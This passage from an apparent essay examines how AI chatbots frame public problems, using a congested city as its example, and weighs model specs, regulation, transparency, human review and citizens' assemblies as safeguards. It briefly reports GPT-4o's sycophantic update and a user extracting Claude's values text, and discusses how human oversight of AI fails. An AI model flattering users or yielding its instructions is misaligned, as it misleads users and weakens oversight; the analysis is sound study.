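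Later in the notes, the critic constructs a stronger version of the argument and finds it more convincing than expected. In it, companies and individuals gain an advantage by using AI systems that serve them slightly badly. They then adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as not caring what happens in twenty years. Most come to prefer AI systems that play down the problem, and they dismiss warnings from people who use more truthful ones. This version is much closer to the concern about frames, because people protect the feedback loop themselves. Nobody has measured how likely this scenario is.

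### What can break a loop

Events that the dominant frame did not anticipate can interrupt any of these loops. During the 1973 oil crisis, the Dutch government banned most driving on Sundays, and for a few weeks people could see what streets were like without cars. They walked and cycled on empty motorways. Such events supply evidence that didn't come from a model, which is what lets the group in Qiu and colleagues' equations recover. But people also have to interpret the events, and if they all ask the same few AI systems what a fuel shortage means for their city, the answers may be mostly about keeping traffic moving.

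Competition between AI models helps if their biases differ. In the simplified opinion model, if half the messages went through a tool that added 2 points and half through one that subtracted 2, the average would not move. But the editing study found similar biases across companies, so more suppliers would make little difference unless some trained their models differently.

Personalisation is less reliable than it sounds. Qiu and colleagues warn that it only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula is more encouraging, because with one person and one AI system the product is λ₁ × λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one side gives more weight to the other's judgment than to its own. The trust trap suggests how a person might come to give the AI system's judgment that much weight.

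People can also turn against AI or its habits. After articles identified "delve" as a word ChatGPT uses unusually often, it became much less common in the abstracts of scientific papers. Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest that avoiding machine-sounding language can become a mark of competence. But a word is easy to spot and replace, and a planner could delete every "delve" from a report without changing its account of the traffic problem.

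People usually turn against a way of seeing a problem only when some of them are suffering from what it leaves out. In 1971, about 3,300 people died on Dutch roads, more than 400 of them children. A journalist whose daughter had been killed helped start a campaign called Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"), and parents blocked streets to demand safer ones. Over the following decades, Dutch cities slowed traffic in residential areas and built thousands of kilometres of cycle paths. The campaigners eventually changed how Dutch people saw their streets, but only after the country had spent more than twenty years rebuilding many of them for cars.

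## Who decides how AI systems present problems, and what transparency reveals

The Dutch parents who blocked streets could find out which officials had designed the streets. Residents who dislike how chatbots explain traffic have a harder task, because they first have to find out whether anyone chose the explanation. Transparency could help them, and it is the first of the three safeguards that are inadequate according to the argument's sixth premise.

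Developers can deliberately choose how a model frames problems when they train it, and operators can do so when they write its standing instructions. Governments can do so by law or through the contracts they sign as customers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a model specification, a developer's statement of how its AI systems should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

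Under the new version, OpenAI sets the outer limits, operators give directions within those limits, and users give directions within the limits set by both. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains a strong default. Users and operators can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because people seem to want to hear it. A model that followed this instruction would mirror its users less than the models tested with loaded questions did. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

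Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in practice. OpenAI added a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set out how models should handle contested questions. On factual questions, they should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, they should generally give context without taking a stance. On topics with several perspectives, they should present the strongest arguments for each and give each space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

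These rules suit a question that everyone recognises as a dispute, such as whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. But "What is wrong with our city's traffic?" looks like a factual question, so a model could follow the rules and still give a single, well-supported explanation based on road capacity. Giving explanations space according to how widely they are accepted could also reinforce the feedback loop between AI answers and public opinion. If AI answers had already made road capacity the most widely accepted explanation, the rule would give it even more space.

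The same version prohibited models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda, and counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as possible ways of steering. This is close to a description of framing, but the rule applies only if the model has an agenda, so it does not cover a frame that a model reproduces because it was common in the training text.

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and still treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The constitution relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It covers a society's reasoning as well as the individual user's, and Anthropic wants Claude to avoid undermining the structures that support public debate and self-government. One of its two main examples of such harm is the loss of epistemic autonomy, which is people's ability to reason and reach conclusions for themselves.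 Anthropic also worries about dependence on AI, and about people's views becoming more alike because one system talks to so many of them. On political subjects, it wants Claude not to volunteer its opinions and to lean towards balanced information.

These aims come closer to the concern about society than OpenAI's rules do, but Anthropic's test for manipulation has a similar gap. The warning sign is an attempt to influence someone in a way that Claude would not want to disclose, or that would upset the person if they found out. The test would miss a model that attributes traffic to a shortage of roads because most of its training text did, since this involves no attempt to influence anyone and no hidden motive.

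A published standard doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the company's Model Spec prohibited this.

It is also unclear who should have a say in these documents. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that Anthropic doesn't explain who has to approve changes. A Lawfare article asks where a company would get the authority to issue a "constitution" at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has invited people to say where they disagree with the new Spec. In an earlier exercise, OpenAI compared the public's preferences among AI answers with those of a model applying the Spec. The two agreed about 80 percent of the time, but disagreements clustered in areas including political content.

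### Instructions that users don't see

Operators have a lot of freedom under OpenAI's rules. In the 2025 version, they could instruct the model to take a side and to keep that instruction private. If a user asked about it, the model was supposed to refuse to reveal it, and to lie only as a last resort. The rules were stricter for ChatGPT itself, where outside companies could not add biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Mowshowitz found that the new version left the order of authority among OpenAI, operators and users essentially unchanged.

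OpenAI trusted competition to keep operators from setting overly restrictive rules, reasoning that products with such rules would do badly in an open market. This is reasonable for an airline's customer service bot, but a city has only one planning department, and residents who can't tell that its chatbot is instructed to discuss only road capacity have no reason to look elsewhere.

### What governments require

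China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content such as incitement to subvert state power. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets tests for these duties. Providers need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and in testing it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and culture, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

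The second set of questions is more relevant to framing. Users notice a refusal, but an answer that presents the political system in an approved way looks like any other answer. Someone in a Chinese city who asks about traffic jams could probably get a good account of bus lanes and housing, but might not get one that blamed officials whom residents cannot vote out.

In the United States, a July 2025 executive order covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, which must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

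Supporters of the order can point to a real problem. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had not allowed for cases where that made no sense. But the order is slanted too, because the only example of an ideological dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, with no equivalent from the right.

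The American rule is much narrower than the Chinese one, since a company can avoid it by not selling to the government. It may still affect the public, because a developer might find it easier to change one model for everybody than to maintain a separate version for agencies. Like the developers' own rules, it targets judgments that somebody inserted on purpose, so a model that had absorbed road engineers' view of traffic from its training text would comply.

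### An owner who disliked an answer

On 10 July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was polarisation fuelled by misinformation. Elon Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates, which Musk had been warning about for years.

*The New York Times* reported this exchange in September 2025 and also tested how Grok's answers to political questions had changed. xAI publishes Grok's standing instructions, so the newspaper could run the model with successive versions and ask the same 41 questions each time. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

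The question about civilisation has no agreed answer, so a fact-checker could not have objected to either version. Musk's intervention replaced one problem with another in one day, which is a clear case of setting the agenda.

The public found out about it partly because Musk announced it. Journalists could examine the wider changes only because xAI had begun publishing Grok's instructions after an earlier scandal. In May 2025, Grok had started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the instructions. Journalists would have had far less to examine if an owner had said nothing and changed the model's training instead of its instructions.

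### Four things transparency can mean

People who call for transparency in AI may want to know any of four things. The table applies each to the congested city, using invented figures in the last row.

| What people learn | Example from the congested city | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| That AI was used | A chatbot wrote the council's leaflet on traffic | How the leaflet defines the problem, and why |
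| What instructions and values the model was given | The planning department told its chatbot to discuss only road capacity | Frames that come from the training text |
| Which other frames an answer left out | The answer treats lost time as the problem and omits children's safety | Whether the model usually leaves this out |
| How a model's frames are distributed over many answers | Out of 1,000 answers, 700 begin with road capacity and none mentions crossings | Where the pattern came from |

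### Whether labels reduce influence

Telling people that AI wrote a text is the simplest and most tested kind of transparency. Isabel Gallegos of Stanford University and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, the labels made no significant difference to how much people's views changed.

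In experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labelling a news headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it or want to share it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. The AI label reduced belief and willingness to share even when the headline was true or a person had written it. Participants tended to assume that AI had produced the whole article without human supervision.

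The two results are compatible. Readers usually have to take a headline on trust, so its source matters to them, whereas a policy message gives reasons that can persuade them regardless of who wrote it. A chatbot's explanation of traffic is more like the policy message, so labeling it as AI-written would probably do little, just as warnings about bias failed in the autocomplete experiments. A resident who has opened a chatbot also already knows that she is reading AI text.

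Labels may be more useful on text that reaches people second-hand. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI wrote part or all of about 9 percent of recent American news articles. Machine-readable labels would help researchers measure how much of a city's public debate came from AI, even if readers ignored them. They would also help developers keep AI text out of the training data for later models, though that alone wouldn't break the feedback loop.

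### What Article 50 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes this first kind of transparency a legal duty. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Amendments in 2026 gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market.

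Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered by AI. They must also disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The council's traffic leaflet would therefore need no visible label if an official had checked it and the council took editorial responsibility for it. A label would show residents that AI had written the leaflet, but not that the leaflet presented traffic as a shortage of roads.

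Article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose a chatbot's political instructions, the frames an answer omitted or the pattern across many answers. A separate part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Researchers can use that summary to find sources to examine, but it doesn't show how those sources describe traffic.

### What outsiders can do with published instructions

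An outsider discovered Anthropic's values document before the company published it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values. The text came from the model's training, not its standing instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was real, and the company released the full constitution in January 2026. Without her confirmation, it would have been hard to rule out that the model had made up some of the text.

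Since then, outsiders have been able to examine the document and the people behind it. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, profiled the ethicists who shape Claude's values. Mowshowitz used OpenAI's dated versions of the Model Spec to identify what the company had added and removed. Researchers could trace Grok's uneven treatment of posts about abortion to a single guideline because they had the instructions and could delete that guideline.

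None of this protected people who had already read the answers. Most users will never open an 84-page constitution, but transparency can still help them if others read it, just as a company finds it harder to mislead shareholders who don't read its accounts when analysts do. A reporter who obtained the planning department's instructions could expose the scheme with one quotation. A rival developer could advertise a chatbot that treated housing and safety fairly.

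The US order relies partly on this kind of disclosure, since it lets vendors be open about ideological judgments by sharing a model's instructions, specifications or test results. But an instruction often reveals little about its effects. "Be neutral" could produce a good answer about traffic or one that covers only roads, and nobody can tell which without asking the model. Disclosure also works best when the instructions contain something scandalous. If the department had told its chatbot only to be helpful and accurate, the instructions would look fine and the answers might be just as narrow.

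### Finding what an answer left out

Someone who learns which frames an answer left out can use them to object to it. There is some evidence that this helps. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found in 2004 that people who saw opposing frames together tended to choose the position that fitted their values, whereas a single frame could pull them away from it. A chatbot could end its answer about traffic by saying that it treated lost time as the problem, and that some people worry more about dangerous crossings or fumes.

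Nobody can list every omitted frame, and trying would make an answer unreadable. If the same model writes the list, it may leave out the same frames it left out of its answers. Developers could check for such gaps by comparing the lists with the concerns residents raise at public meetings.

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes letting people judge whether an AI's answer is fair. Under his definition, as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve.

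This is a better test than a developer's own opinion of its balance, but someone has to identify the sides first. Drivers who want a bypass and drivers who want a cheaper junction might approve in equal numbers of an answer about journey times. Parents worried about a crossing would not count as a side until somebody recognised them as part of the dispute. The test is therefore weakest for views that nobody has organised around yet.

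### Counting frames over many answers

A single answer can't show whether a model favours a frame, so researchers can ask it an open question hundreds of times, varying the wording and the description of the user, and count how often each frame appears. Suppose none of 300 answers mentions children's safety. If the model mentioned it 1 percent of the time, the chance of 300 omissions would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1 percent.

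Averages can hide differences in what users see. If a model told every driver that the roads were too narrow and every tenant that homes were too far from jobs, its answers would look balanced overall, although each person saw only one frame. The count therefore has to be broken down by kind of user.

Developers already test their models for political balance. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's own evaluation. Such a test can detect a model that helps one political side more than the other, but it would miss one that served both sides equally well while discussing traffic only as a problem of lost time. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* points out that OpenAI never defined "bias" in its research on political bias, even though the company tested for one-sided coverage and for answers that amplified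 users' emotional language.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious system. Companies whose AI systems reach a large audience would report every quarter on their cultural influence. The reports would include a comparison of the variety of language and values in the systems' output with the variety in what people in the country produce. Regulators would set a minimum level of variety, and outside auditors would check the training data. Auditors might also look inside a model for signs that it had merged different cultural ideas into one.

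If people wrote more and more with AI, their writing might become less varied, which would make AI output look better in a comparison with human writing even if it hadn't changed. Regulators could avoid this by comparing AI output with a fixed record of human writing from earlier years, but that record would slowly go out of date. Requiring a minimum level of variety could also reward a chatbot for including bad ideas, such as baseless explanations for a city's traffic that wouldn't help the city.

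### When there was no decision to disclose

Frames that no developer, operator or government chose don't appear in any published instructions. For example, nobody at Microsoft wrote a rule that its chatbot should become the moody Sydney. Sahoo argues that this kind of cultural influence is hard to notice because people come to judge it by the values it taught them, which is also why a society's approval of its new values proves little. If so, even complete disclosure might not provoke objections. Residents who had learned to see traffic as lost time could read that none of a model's 1,000 answers mentioned crossings and see no problem.

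That is a reason to doubt that transparency is enough, but it applies only once the influence has reached nearly everyone. Long before then, a parents' group or a housing charity could use the figures. Counting frames also means that the developer can no longer claim not to know how its model presents problems. Once a company knows that its model begins 700 out of 1,000 answers with road capacity, leaving the model unchanged is a decision that people can ask it to defend. It may have a good defence, such as evidence that road capacity is the main cause of delays in most cities.

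Outsiders can do much of this work without permission, as in the Swedish audit. But they mostly work with invented users, while the answer a real user gets may depend on months of earlier conversations that the system has stored. To find out which frames a city's residents actually saw, outsiders would need records that only the developers hold, and the residents' consent to use them.

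## What a human in the loop can protect

Counting the frames in a model's answers is useful only if someone acts on the result. Governments and companies often give that job to a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve an AI system's proposals before they take effect.

In looser versions of this arrangement, a person monitors a system while it runs and steps in if something looks wrong, or has no regular duties but can shut it down. In the congested city, a planning officer might approve every AI-drafted report, an engineer might watch an AI system adjust the traffic lights, and the department head might be able to switch off both. Approving each report gives someone the most chances to notice a missing frame, while the power to shut a system down gives the fewest, because people rarely use it when the system seems to be working well.

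### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which suppliers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

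None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for listed sensitive areas, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws follows on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to these dates on the grounds that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

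A chatbot that helps a council write about traffic would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's duty concerning automation bias is also modest. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that suppliers have to enable awareness of the bias, and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects the system's design and the setting in which people use it. An official with forty reports to approve by Friday may be aware of automation bias and still sign them all. In the autocomplete experiments, warnings failed to reduce the shift in opinion. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests don't easily fit oversight requirements. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether it works, but has no equally simple test of an overseer's judgment.

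### Why the reviewer needs a view of her own

Human review depends on reviewers having a view of the problem that did not come from the system they are reviewing. Anyone who visits a road can catch a report that gives the wrong number of lanes, but a reviewer will notice that the report leaves out children's safety only if she already thinks of safety as part of the traffic problem.

In an invented example, an AI system writes 1,000 reports on road schemes and omits a key consideration from 100 of them. An independent reviewer misses 30 percent of those omissions, so 30 faulty reports get through. A reviewer who learned about traffic from the same system misses 90 percent, so 90 get through.

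| Who reviews the 1,000 reports | Share of omissions missed | Faulty reports that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One independent reviewer | 30% | 30 |
| One reviewer who learned from the same system | 90% | 90 |
| Two reviewers, independent of the system and of each other | 9% | 9 |
| Two reviewers who learned from the same system and miss the same things | 90% | 90 |

The department with the less independent reviewer may look better run, because she sends back 10 reports instead of 70. A better AI system would not fully make up for her lack of independence. If the system omitted something in only 50 reports, she would still let 45 of them through, more than the independent reviewer did with the worse system.

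Nobody knows the real rates for missing frames. But a planning officer who has asked the same chatbot about traffic for five years could be close to the second row without realising it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that oversight can turn into a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation.

### How well people check AI answers

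People often accept AI answers without checking them, even when they could work out the answer themselves. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They distinguish it from handing over one part of a task while still thinking about the whole, as people do with a calculator.

In their three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

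In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71 percent when its advice was right and about 32 percent when it was wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

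The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure, though it includes puzzles on which people didn't consult the chatbot. Shaw also cautioned, in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that structured puzzles don't give a complete picture of how people use AI.

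Motivation and feedback helped participants in the third experiment reject wrong advice. Those who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right, rejected it 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the control group. An official who approves a narrow report gets no such feedback, since the figures in it may all be correct and it may be years before anyone sees what the new road has done to the streets around it.

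A reviewer can also protect a decision by admitting that she doesn't know enough to approve it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice makes people much less likely to admit they don't know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They deliberately used a weak model that was nearly always wrong about such details, or prepared wrong answers in advance.

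In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6 percent. When the advice appeared unprompted, as in a search summary, the share of questions declined fell from 35 to 1 percent. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. Paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones made them consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but they still declined far less often than people without it.

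Someone with a reliable adviser has less need to say "I don't know", and participants may have assumed that this one was reliable. Film trivia is also very different from planning. But doubts would prompt a reviewer to visit a junction or telephone a school, and she may not have any if she already has a fluent answer.

Even people who start with an independent view may not act on it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for a job. The white and non-white candidates being compared were about equally qualified, and people chose them at equal rates without AI. In other rounds, the same people saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured one group. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) report in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that when the system favoured white candidates for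 high-status jobs, people chose mostly white shortlists 90.4 percent of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, they chose mostly non-white shortlists 90.7 percent of the time.

Because the candidates were so similar, participants lost nothing by following the AI, and some may have used it to break a tie. Recruiters might resist more if it rejected an obviously better candidate. That is only partly reassuring, because rival explanations of a traffic problem can also be about equally well supported, which gives a reviewer little reason to depart from the one she is reading. This kind of human review is also common. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

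### An older warning and what came after it

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021; published 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Many concerned systems that score individuals, such as those that estimate whether a defendant would be safe to release before trial. Green found two flaws in these policies. First, most research suggested that people could not reliably do the checking expected of them. Second, the policies made faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the junior official who had signed off.

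Some later research supports him. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Experience helped only a little when an AI system suggested a wrong answer without explaining it. The tutors also got it wrong in 66 percent of cases, and the public in about 76 percent.

The evidence on judges is more encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes recent studies in which people often overrode AI recommendations. Overriding the AI doesn't always improve decisions, but in one study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. They may have been better at picking out what mattered from additional information, such as aggravating circumstances or a pretrial officer's recommendation. The study is small, but it suggests that reviewers add most when they have information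 the system lacks. For example, a planning officer who walks her son past the junction every morning might catch an omission that a more senior colleague would miss.

Neither side of this argument has strong evidence. *Man and machine* cites a review that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of its studies. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on human oversight is theoretical or uses artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their actual jobs. Green's claim that oversight is unreliable still looks right as a warning to lawmakers, but it is too sweeping to apply to every reviewer.

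### Where governments define a problem

Green was writing mostly about algorithms that help officials apply a policy to one person. Officials can now also use large language models while deciding what a policy should be. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) divide that work into collecting information, interpreting it, combining it and drafting the policy, and they assume that none of these steps is neutral. The table shows how each step could define the problem in the congested city.

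| Step | What the AI system does | How it can narrow the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Searches residents' letters for "congestion" | Misses letters about dangerous crossings |
| Interpretation | Compares junctions by average delay | Treats a quick but dangerous junction as a success |
| Synthesis | Sorts 2,000 consultation replies into themes | Puts worries about children under "other comments" |
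| Drafting | Writes up the options | Offers two routes for a bypass |

An official who reviews only the final draft sees it after the first three steps have largely settled what the problem is. She could reject both routes, but she would have to go back to the letters to learn that residents had written about crossings.

CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Officials should decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, and remain able to do the work without it. They should check its output against original sources, and a named person should answer for each decision it contributes to. At every step, they should ask which people or ideas the model has underrepresented and look for them elsewhere. They should also disclose how they used the model, in more detail when it contributed to the substance of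 a policy and not just the wording.

Checking sources would catch an invented traffic study, but not a selection of real studies that all measure delay. The fairness principle comes closest to addressing missing frames, because it applies while officials are still collecting and sorting the evidence. But it works only if they can think of what is missing. Fourie and colleagues warn that officials who rely on models may become worse at analysis, so the advice to remain able to work without the model helps preserve that ability. The accountability principle could have the effect Green feared if the named person had little chance of spotting the omission.

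The principles are advice, and the paper doesn't test whether following them improves policy. It discloses that a language model helped collect and combine its sources and drafted its summary table, though its authors checked the facts and sources and take responsibility for the argument. The paper also suggests using models to question officials' interpretations. That could help a planning department full of road engineers, who might be more likely to hear about housing or school hours from a chatbot than from one another.

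### Ways to keep reviewers independent

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main ways to reduce overreliance. One helps people understand the AI system, usually through explanations, and the other makes them consider the evidence for themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. A reviewer may have to redo much of the analysis to check whether a report has overlooked a whole way of seeing the traffic problem.

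Reviewers can write down their own judgment before they see the AI system's. According to *AI Watchdog*, techniques like this, which interrupt automatic acceptance, have reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three such techniques failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially among participants who were less inclined to effortful thinking.

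A planning officer could spend ten minutes listing what a report should cover before she opens it. Over 1,000 reports, that would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. The list would protect her from being swayed by the report, but not from what she learned from the same chatbot last year. A department could deal with that by giving some reviews to people who seldom use AI, or who already know the street.

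A reviewer could put the same question to a second AI system. If each system omits safety in 10 percent of reports, and their omissions are independent, both will omit it in only 1 percent. If the second omits it in 80 percent of the reports where the first does, both will omit it in 8 percent, and the department will have gained very little by paying for a second system. The Swedish audit and the study of AI editing both found similar leanings in systems from different companies, so the second case may be closer to the truth. A department could measure how often the omissions overlap by running both systems on old schemes whose problems it already knows.

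**Requiring alternatives.** A council could refuse to consider any report that doesn't define the problem in at least two ways. The prompt reviewers get also seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people checking AI-written plans and drafts for errors. People given "what if" prompts missed errors most often, and those asked to examine assumptions missed them least often. The experiment didn't measure whether people noticed missing ways of defining the problem, but it suggests asking "what does this report take for granted?" instead of only "what if we did something else?"

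The obvious way to get around such a rule is to offer alternatives that nobody would choose or that hardly differ, such as an eastern and a western bypass. If the same model writes both alternatives, both may leave out the same thing. The council would do better to take one alternative from people who object to the scheme, though somebody would have to find them and help them make their case.

Building in a delay gives a reviewer more time to think, but that alone doesn't seem to be enough. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with unlimited time followed wrong advice on 75 percent of the puzzles for which they consulted the chatbot, and people with 30 seconds did so on 72 percent. But unlimited time didn't require anyone to wait, and the participants were solving puzzles rather than making planning decisions. A month's delay could help if the reviewer used it to visit the junction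 at half past three, when school ends. It would also leave a dangerous crossing unchanged for another month, so delays are better suited to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a motorway, than to repairs.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons for agreeing with an AI system as well as for disagreeing, keeping their workload manageable and auditing a sample of their approvals. It also recommends training them on cases known to be wrong. A department could remove an important consideration from a few reports, check whether reviewers noticed and tell them straight afterwards. This would give them some of the feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but it would train them to spot only omissions the department had already thought of.

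### Approving decisions and choosing aims

A reviewer can be careful and independent and still have no say in what the decisions are for. Suppose an AI system ranks 200 road schemes by the minutes they would save drivers. A planning officer checks every ranking, corrects fifteen errors and rejects three schemes that would flood. She may have done her job perfectly without ever having to ask whether minutes saved were the right measure. Switching the system off wouldn't raise that question either, because her colleagues could use a spreadsheet to rank the next 200 schemes by the same measure.

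Green defines human oversight as judgment exercised when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, and distinguishes it from democratic ways of governing algorithms. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency should have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight the agency plans. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. In the congested city, that would let a parent object to the measure itself before the city used it to rank anything.

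The process would be slow, and it suits a single-purpose scoring tool better than a chatbot that planners use for dozens of tasks nobody listed in advance. It also relies on the public, rather than the planning office, to think independently, and the public may have learned about traffic from the same AI systems as the officials.

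## What public deliberation can protect

Public deliberation can protect the aims behind the individual decisions that human oversight protects. In the congested city, residents would hear evidence, argue about what the streets are for and agree on an aim. Officials and their AI systems would then have to work toward it.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lottery, often 50 to 200, and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. Members hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, talk in small groups with a trained facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

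Ireland's assembly, which first met in 2016, had 99 citizens and was chaired by a judge. It spent five weekends on the constitutional clause that made nearly all abortion illegal. Members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision, and 64 percent of them voted to allow abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the clause. The assembly could only advise, and its conclusions took effect because parliament and the voters acted on them.

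Choosing an assembly by lottery offers some protection against a shared way of seeing a problem. Suppose 98 percent of residents see traffic as lost time and 2 percent see it as a danger to children. A random assembly of 100 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one person from the 2 percent. That person still has to speak up, but has several weekends to do so.

### Who writes the question

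Somebody has to tell the assembly what to discuss, and the wording can settle most of the matter before members meet.

| Question for the assembly | What the wording already settles |
|---|---|
| Should the bypass run east or west of the city? | The city needs a bypass |
| How can the city reduce traffic jams? | Lost time is the problem |
| How can the city make journeys quicker, safer and cleaner? | Three aims count, in no fixed order |
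| What are the city's streets for? | Very little, though the answers may be too vague to act on |

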